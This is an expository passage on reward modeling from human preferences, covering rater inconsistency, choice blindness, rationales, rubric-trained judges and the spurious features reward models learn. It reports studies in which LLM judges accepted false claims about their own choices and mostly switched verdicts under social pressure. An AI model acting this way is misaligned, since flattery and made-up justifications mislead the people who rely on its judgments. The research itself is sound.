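| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Approach C has the highest total but is never the best answer to a question. If raters compare every pair without error, A wins four of its six comparisons and C wins three, so standard RLHF picks A. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that every method of learning from choices has bad cases like this, even with unlimited data, and that the worst-case loss grows with the number of approaches the model could use. They expect the problem to hurt reasoning most, because habits such as backtracking make many answers slightly worse but save a few from failing.

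Scores would settle this example if raters used the scale consistently. The evidence favours scoring over comparison for tasks with a clear criterion, such as following instructions. It is much less clear for matters of taste, because there is no independent standard to show which method leads raters to be distracted by irrelevant features.

### What clinicians' votes track

Expertise might help raters look past style. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied a platform where more than 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. For 5,168 comparisons, the data were complete enough to check whether the scores explained the votes.

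The clinicians rarely chose an answer they had scored lower on safety. They chose the less accurate answer in 2.1% of comparisons and the more harmful one in 4.0%. But in 39% of comparisons the answer they chose was no more accurate than the other, and in 46% it was no less harmful. On all the safety criteria together, 19.8% of votes went to an answer with no advantage.

Elhassan and colleagues correctly treat these votes as carrying no positive safety signal, but in most of them the two answers had equal harmlessness scores. Such ties made up 42% of comparisons. If both answers are safe, a clinician has to choose on some other ground, and doing so isn't a mistake. The vote does harm if a developer later trains on it as though it were about safety.

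The team then tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. They scored each model with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives each answer a 50% chance and 1 for a model that predicts every vote correctly with certainty. The model based on differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. The model based on differences in length, clarity and completeness, which the team calls surface features, scored 0.588. Whether an answer refused the request or told the patient to seek care explained almost nothing, with a score of 0.0002. A model using all the features scored 0.731.

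The clinicians' actual choices had a typical predicted probability of 73% using the safety features, 75% using the surface features, and 83% using the full set.

The values for the two main groups of features, surface and safety, add up to 1.14, but the full model reaches only 0.731, so the groups must overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety features raises the value by 0.18, and adding safety to surface raises it by 0.14. The remaining 0.41 could come from either group. Accurate answers tended to be clear and complete, so the votes can't show which quality the clinicians were rewarding.

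Completeness is also questionable as a "surface" feature, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is less safe. The same clinicians voted on the answers and scored them for clarity and completeness, so someone who already liked an answer may have been more inclined to call it clear. That would make clarity look more influential than it was, and the same bias could inflate the safety scores. Length is the only surface feature that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the preferred answers were longer on average.

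### Asking the same person twice

Two raters could disagree because they want different things, but that makes it harder to explain why one rater would change their judgment a few days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

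Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better". The other 24 comparisons were not all reversals, because participants could also call the answers about the same.

With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Still, the conditions were favourable, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

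Leaving ties aside, a rater who picks their favourite in each pair 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would make the same choice twice 68% of the time. One such choice gives only about 0.28 bits of information about which answer is the favourite, and there is further uncertainty about which part of the answer made it the favourite.

### Preferences that people make up as they go

The 80% calculation assumes that the rater has a favourite. According to Slovic's *The construction of preference*, one of the main themes of decision research is that people often construct their preferences while answering the question. Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, also suggests this.

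In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training data. They sort raters' responses into four kinds and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

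| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
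| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Only the second kind carries any information about what the rater values. A rater may find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced on one day and evasive on another, and both concerns are reasonable. No single part of such a reply determines its score, because the same words count for or against it depending on what the rater has in mind.

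Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts the team judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The counts in the table do not show how common each kind is in preference data generally. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at cases that were already inconsistent, and classified them largely by content. They attributed inconsistent scores for a greeting to a non-attitude because a greeting gave no plausible basis for a preference, but the person might have been using the scale differently that day. The scores were also for single items, and the team accepts that comparing two concrete responses can be easier, and that many such comparisons,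 especially where one response is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

They give four signs that a preference is real: it stays the same over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with the person's related attitudes. The 68% figure concerns only the first sign, and most preference datasets can't be used to check even that, because the same person rarely judges the same responses twice.

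Existing models of choice already allow for inconsistency. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, that counts as a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but not when raters have no preference or when their answers follow something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. More data averages out random answers, but it makes the influence of an irrelevant feature more certain.

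In PluriHarms, the errors leaned toward lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is still unclear whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better, since raters can be consistent and still be wrong.

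Consistent raters can also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want something they can act on. Each could give the same verdict every time while rewarding a different part of the same response, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Researchers would have to compare patterns of answers across groups or ask the raters what they took the word to mean.

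## How far raters' stated reasons can be trusted and used

The most direct way to find out which part of a response decided a choice is to ask the rater. Someone comparing the two Moon answers might write "A gives the correct date", which singles out one difference and takes a few seconds to type. A stated reason like this, called a rationale, helps with credit assignment only if the difference it names influenced the choice. A rater swayed by the neat list could still sincerely write about the date.

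### What people can report about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

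In another study, researchers gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact. An annotator who marked those lines as the source of the passage's impact would have been sincere but wrong, so raters' stated reasons need the same caution even when they are attached to marked spans.

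Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a reaction. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application, varying five facts about the applicant, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed what the influences would be.

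For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports of how much each fact influenced them correlated 0.94 with the facts' real effects, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. People share clear ideas about what shows intelligence, and here those ideas happened to be right.

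Each of these correlations rests on only five facts. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

If they are right, a rationale is most trustworthy when the real cause is noticeable and people would expect it to matter, as with a wrong date in a factual answer. People would almost never report being influenced by order, position or contrast with the previous item. Training helps in one way, because clinicians and stockbrokers can describe the rules they learned for weighing evidence, and their judgments partly follow those rules. But an annotator whose guidelines put accuracy first can cite accuracy for any choice, even one based on formatting.

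### Evidence that people often do know

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

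Around half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. When these participants are excluded, the averages are still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of named attributes and asked about a long run of choices, whereas a rater explaining a preference for a chatbot answer has to come up with the attributes and is explaining only one choice. The comparison of weights also didn't test for an influence that participants would find implausible, like the position of the stockings. A rater may know that they care about accuracy and still not notice that a bullet list changed a particular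 decision.

The study is also relevant to the scoring formula r = a·c + b·s, which adds up everything a rater values. A weighted sum of all the attributes described the choices of only 40% of participants. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding by one attribute and ignoring the rest. For those people, a short rationale naming one attribute could be a complete account of the choice.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

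The stockings study showed that position influenced the group's choices, but it couldn't show that any particular person had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had already developed a method that could detect when an individual gave a false reason.

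*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Even counting swapped photographs that people picked out in a later interview, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

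Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations for photographs they had chosen and their explanations for photographs swapped in for their choice. Confident, specific wording is therefore no guide to whether a reason is genuine. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in photograph had, so it can't have been their reason for choosing the other. But other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were given looked solemn.

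*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot responses. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless response. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked for a justification. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials.

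| Justification | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected: the participant notices the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: it refers to the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| Accepted: it refers to the response shown | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in response had |
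| Generic: it would fit either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about the object's brightness.

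Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but their reasons are clearly invented only in the 42 accepted cases. Of the 111 undetected justifications that point to one of the two responses, 69 (62%) point to the one the participant really chose. Those participants remembered something about their choice, although they overlooked that the page showed a different text. Their reasons were at least about the right response, though they may not have caused the choice.

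The page had no A or B label and no side-by-side view, so participants couldn't compare the texts again while explaining. Someone might have had a good reason for the original choice, forgotten it, and described whatever was on the screen. The accepted cases therefore show that people can make up reasons afterwards, but not that the original choices had no reason. Raters may also forget this material easily, since they skip much of what they are supposed to compare. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses visible, which should make such mistakes rarer.

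Wu treats an undetected swap as a corrupted training signal. But in ordinary annotation, the platform records the choice when the rater makes it, and nobody swaps the responses afterwards. The experiment is direct evidence about written reasons but much weaker evidence about labels. The more relevant result for labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

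### Telling LLM judges that they chose the other response

Wu asked fifteen LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 to choose the better response in each of 200 pairs from the same dataset and explain why. Wu then calmly told the judge it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a false statement and praised the response it had just called unhelpful and repetitive.

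The judges had an advantage over people because they could reread their earlier answer in the conversation. A second version removed the explanation from that answer, leaving only the choice. Four judges then accepted significantly more false statements, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still detected nearly every false statement, and one did better without its explanation. Most judges therefore didn't need their explanation to spot the error, but they could do so just by checking the transcript, so this doesn't show that a judge knows what caused its first choice.

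Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error invalidated the test for two. A judge that switches so readily can produce a fluent rationale for either response, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence that the choice was well founded.

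### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected labels in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

The smaller model's average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem, because the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% wrong labels, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell to chance at 50%.

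However, a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is damaged. Suppose raters choose one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. If 16.3% of labels are then swapped at random, that response gets only 77% of the labels, and the margin that fits them is 1.2. A reward model should become less confident when its data become noisier, and it can do so without changing which response it ranks higher.

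More worryingly, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% and 20% wrong labels and 0.29 with 30%. It then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had shrunk towards zero. Wu reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.16.

Random swaps weaken the link between the labels and every feature equally. At 30%, any average difference between chosen and rejected responses, in accuracy or length, shrinks to 40% of its original size. The swaps therefore don't make length more predictive of the labels relative to accuracy. The rise is probably because length is easy to learn from weak evidence, while accuracy takes many clean examples. At 50% the labels contain no information, so the remaining tendency to rank longer responses higher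 must come from the pretrained model or the training procedure.

Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu connects this to choice blindness, because the LLM judges accepted false statements more often when their first choice was weak. But a choice counted as weak when the judge had disagreed with the dataset's human label, which doesn't measure the judge's confidence. The human participants gave only a choice, so we can't tell from the study whether people miss swaps more often when the choice is close.

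Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with that clean model raised the score by 0.335. Selecting with the model trained on 50% wrong labels didn't raise it, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. That rise is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. Because the clean model also somewhat favored longer responses, the experiment shows how far the corrupted models departed from it, not how people would have judged the responses.

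### Adding reasons to the training data

An unreliable reason can still be useful in training if it directs the model to something that ought to matter. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, found a simple way to include rationales in the loss. They asked a language model to explain why the chosen response was better, then added a second term to the DPO loss:

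loss = −log sigmoid(margin) − γ log π(rationale | prompt, both responses, which one won)

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second trains the policy to write the rationale given the pair and the result, and the constant γ sets the weight of this term. In these early experiments, the policy needed as little as a third of the data to match ordinary DPO. With the same amount of data, rationales improved its win rate against the model from before preference training by 8–9%. When the rationales mentioned conciseness, the policy's responses became much shorter, so the content of the reasons affected its behaviour.

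The formula doesn't connect the reason to particular tokens, though, and the margin is the same as before. A policy could learn to write "A gives the correct date" when asked for an explanation and still increase the margin by making bullet lists more likely. When the method works, it is because the same network learns both the preferences and the explanations, and learning to explain a preference can change what the network learns from it.

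The language model that wrote the rationales had the label showing which response won, but no access to the rater. Like the observers in the job-application study, it could only identify what would plausibly have mattered. Just and colleagues support their method with a mathematical analysis in which rationales help most when they predict the preference well and the responses alone would lead to a biased prediction. But a reason written to fit a known label can predict that label perfectly without being the rater's reason.

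Human-written reasons at least come from the person who made the choice. Each pair in the HelpSteer3 data has explanations from several annotators, so developers can look for reasons that recur. Agreement among annotators suggests that a reason is sensible, but it is weaker evidence that the reason caused their choices. People who share ideas about what makes a good answer will give similar explanations even when something else influenced them.

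### Rewarding a judge for the right reason

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to work out which differences between two responses should decide the comparison before it picks a winner. First, a large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, produces worked examples in four steps, without seeing the human label at any point.

First, the teacher lists up to six differences between the responses, quoting both texts, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. A material difference affects something like factual correctness, sound reasoning or a requirement in the prompt. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. For the Moon answers, the year would be material and the bullet list immaterial.

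The second step turns the material differences into a short rubric. The teacher sees the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, because a model that sees both responses can form a preference first and then write criteria to defend it, much as people do when they explain a choice. The criteria also mustn't reveal the answer, so one might be "gives the date of the landing correctly", without naming the year.

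In the third step, the teacher is given the responses again and picks a winner or declares a tie on each criterion. In the fourth step, it weighs these results and picks an overall winner. Chen and colleagues then discard every example whose winner differs from the human label, or whose quotations don't appear word for word in the responses.

Hiding the responses is only a partial safeguard. The list of differences contains quotations of up to 20 words from each response, and quotations such as "1969" and "1968" are enough for a teacher with the correct date of the Moon landing to identify the better answer. The safeguard also applies only to the teacher's examples. The finished judge writes the differences, rubric, criterion-by-criterion results and verdict in one go, with access to both responses throughout.

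More importantly, the filter can keep an example with a reason the rater never had. Suppose a rater chose answer A because of its list, and the teacher chose A because of its date. Their choices match, so the example stays in the training set with the teacher's reason. If another rater chose the answer with the wrong date because they liked its list, the teacher would probably disagree, and the example would drop out. The procedure therefore replaces raters' reasons with ones that meet the developers' definition of what should matter, which may well be the better thing to train on.

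About 109,000 examples came from four datasets, including HelpSteer3. Chen and colleagues trained two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, to imitate 50,000 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs, with this reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (total match score / K)

The reference evidence is a set of K material differences and criteria from the teacher's example. Another language model compares the judge's claims with this set and gives each match a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence for the Moon pair has two items, the difference in the year and the criterion about the date. A judge that picks A gets a reward of 1 if it states both items, 0.5 if it states only one, and 0 if it picks A purely because of the list. A judge that picks B also gets 0.

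Two rules make the score harder to inflate. Only the judge's first claims count, up to the number of reference items, so a long list of guesses doesn't help. Each claim can match only one item, which stops a vague remark such as "A is more accurate" from earning credit several times.

Chen and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training versions of the 8-billion-parameter model without it. They measured spurious correctness, meaning correct verdicts that the judge reached without evidence matching the reference.

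| Training | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence rewards added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| A claim may match several items | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
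| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled spurious correctness. It also raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which includes attractive styling as a distraction. Adding the rewards for the verdict and the comments worked worse than multiplying them, because a judge could still get some reward for plausible comments after picking the wrong response.

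A test on HelpSteer3 pairs where annotators agreed shows the same pattern. Training the judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of the reference evidence it found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%, and spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. The full method raised accuracy to 77.7% and the share of evidence found to 79.6%, and it reduced spurious correctness to 4.6%.

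Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering the differences that humans use. The reference evidence for the test came from another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, which converted the pairs into the method's format, and the reference evidence for training came from the teacher. A low rate of spurious correctness therefore means that the judge gives the reasons a strong model would give, which is what the full method is rewarded for. The RM-Bench results are better evidence, because the correct verdicts there don't depend on the teacher. The full method beat training on verdicts alone by 4.3 points, which suggests that supervising the reasons makes a judge less vulnerable to style.

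The comparison with other judges is less impressive. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 81.1% over the two benchmarks, against 79.6% for the best proprietary judge tested. But the proprietary judges were 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o scored higher on RewardBench alone, with 86.7% against 86.1%.

When Chen and colleagues used the judge's preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 36.2% to 42.5%. Training it instead on preferences from Skywork-RM, a conventional reward model that gives no reasons, raised the win rate to 41.5%.

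## What reward models learn from the differences between responses

A conventional reward model outputs a score with no explanation, so finding out what produced the score takes separate analysis. Researchers can study which features predict that a response will win in the training data, and which features change the trained model's score when the rest of the response stays the same.

Testing whether bullet lists predict the preference label takes thousands of labelled pairs in which only one response has a list. Testing whether a list changes the reward model's score takes a single answer about the Moon mission in two versions, one naming the crew in a list and the other in a sentence. The two results can differ. The score may not change with a feature that predicts the label, because the model has learned a better predictor, and it may change a lot with a feature that barely predicts the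 label.

### Finding the features that predict a choice

Researchers usually choose in advance which features to test, such as length or flattery, so they find only what they thought to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead identified the features from the data. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a long row of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other to represent how the two responses differ.

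They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned to reconstruct each of these differences from a limited set of features. It had 32 features for each dataset and could use only about four per pair, which pushed it towards differences that recur across many pairs.

The ingredients, or features, start out as unnamed numbers. To name one, the team showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked how the responses differed. The model might answer "uses emojis". A second model then used only that description to judge 300 other pairs, and the team dropped any feature whose description didn't reliably predict its values.

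The last step relates each feature to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it makes responses longer. The team then converted β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has the feature, at equal length.

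Movva and colleagues compared these features' predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, the readable features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. They calculated that the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

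That is a lot for about four features per pair, but the team had first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method would probably detect the list in the Moon pair but not the year.

One of the datasets, Community Alignment, includes annotators' written explanations, which the method did not use. A language model compared the explanations for 5,000 pairs with the features and judged that 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random. The explanations and active features therefore overlap, but neither shows what caused a choice. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this about their features and add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced anyone's choice.

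### Datasets that reward opposite things

LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to talk to a model about their own values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
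| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Structured formatting and direct answers raise a response's win rate in most of the datasets, but many of the other preferences conflict. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena voters penalised refusals more than any other feature. Developers often train a reward model on a mixture of such datasets, and the model then has to average the conflicting preferences or learn which ones apply to which kinds of prompt.

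The sustainability result shows how an incidental difference can recur throughout a dataset. The Community Alignment annotators were probably rejecting responses for being irrelevant, because when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could nevertheless learn to mark down sustainability itself, even in answers to a question about recycling.

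How developers generate responses determines which differences a reward model can learn from. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, which differed in style and in whether they would engage with a topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, so its responses differ more in content and less in style.

Pooling annotators' choices hides further disagreement. Community Alignment reports that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, but estimates that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would favor bullet points for those people too.

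Movva and colleagues also showed that a reward model learns voters' preference against refusals. A model trained on LMArena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. The team then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety questions, and its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark did not change significantly. Because the swap was the only change to the data, the votes against refusals must have caused much of the original failure.

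### Simple patterns and their odds ratios

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for cruder patterns that a line of code can check. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns such as "more than 300 words", each written as an expression that is true or false of any text. A statistical test then checks whether each pattern is associated with the labels, correcting for the number of patterns tried. A pattern has to pass again on held-out examples.

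They applied this search to RewardBench 2. The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. It is the odds of an outcome when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the response | Outcome | Odds ratio | Outcome's share with the pattern | Outcome's share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
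| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% | 72% |

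Length and lists count against a response in one part of the benchmark, and headings count in its favour in another. None of 95 candidate patterns passed in the part that tests precise instruction-following.

Ravuru and Srivastava call these patterns spurious, but some are part of a correct answer, and a search over surface patterns can't distinguish those from shortcuts. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to include an apology, so the apology is part of what a correct answer looks like. The highest odds ratio, 161, belongs to refusals of requests for personal information. Another pattern, the name of a Harry Potter house, has an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to annotation noise, but the names were more likely correct answers to a question asking for a house.

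RewardBench 2 is a test set, so its patterns show which shortcuts would raise a reward model's score on it. A reward model trained on other data may have learned none of these shortcuts.

*UNMASK* includes a causal check, but Ravuru and Srivastava ran it only on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to classify text. In the main task, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the check, a language model edits the sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the relationship between them, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

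Of the ten patterns that best predicted the labels, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, paired a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, and it affected neither model. Plain negation in the second sentence had an odds ratio of only 2.9 but affected both models, and removing it lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by about eight percentage points. In film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had an effect, although words like "excellent" had odds ratios of around five.

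A strong association in the data does not reliably show what a reward model uses, and two models trained on the same data can use different features. The RewardBench 2 patterns have not been tested causally, because the researchers had no reward model to test them on.

### Features that look weak on average

Another study of HH-RLHF, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), found hardly any surface difference between chosen and rejected texts in the dataset's training pairs, or a sample of them. Chosen texts were on average 16 characters longer, or about three words. Refusals were about equally common in both groups (72–73%), and so were markers of politeness. The correlation between positive tone and being chosen was 0.017. Slightly more of the rejected texts were highly toxic, but nearly all texts in both groups scored close to zero for toxicity.

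Some of this similarity may come from the measurements. The printed examples include the whole conversation in both the chosen and the rejected text, and an average of about 950 characters seems long for a single reply in this dataset. If the measurements included the earlier conversation, they would make the refusal rates more similar, because both sides share that text, but the 16-character difference in length would be unaffected.

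A feature can affect preferences even if it is equally common, on average, in chosen and rejected responses. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests with dangerous ones. Suppose refusing wins 80% of the time for dangerous requests and loses 80% of the time for ordinary ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Chosen and rejected responses would then refuse equally often, although refusal would matter in every pair. Movva and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the same annotators disliked both compliance with illegal requests and evasive answers.

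Oprea and Bâra found that their weak features were still useful. They compared reward models that saw only the text with versions that also received four measurements: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. For the best of ten models, AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding the measurements one at a time gave these results:

| Added to the text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.76 |
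| Length | 0.77 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.84 |

They attribute the gain to interactions among the features. But the four separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the 0.10 gained by adding all four features together, so the measurements seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. An interaction between the features and the text is more plausible. Refusal hardly differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, so it can help only if its effect varies between conversations, and their scoring formula includes a term that allows this. The toxicity score also adds knowledge from outside HH-RLHF, because it comes from a separate classifier.

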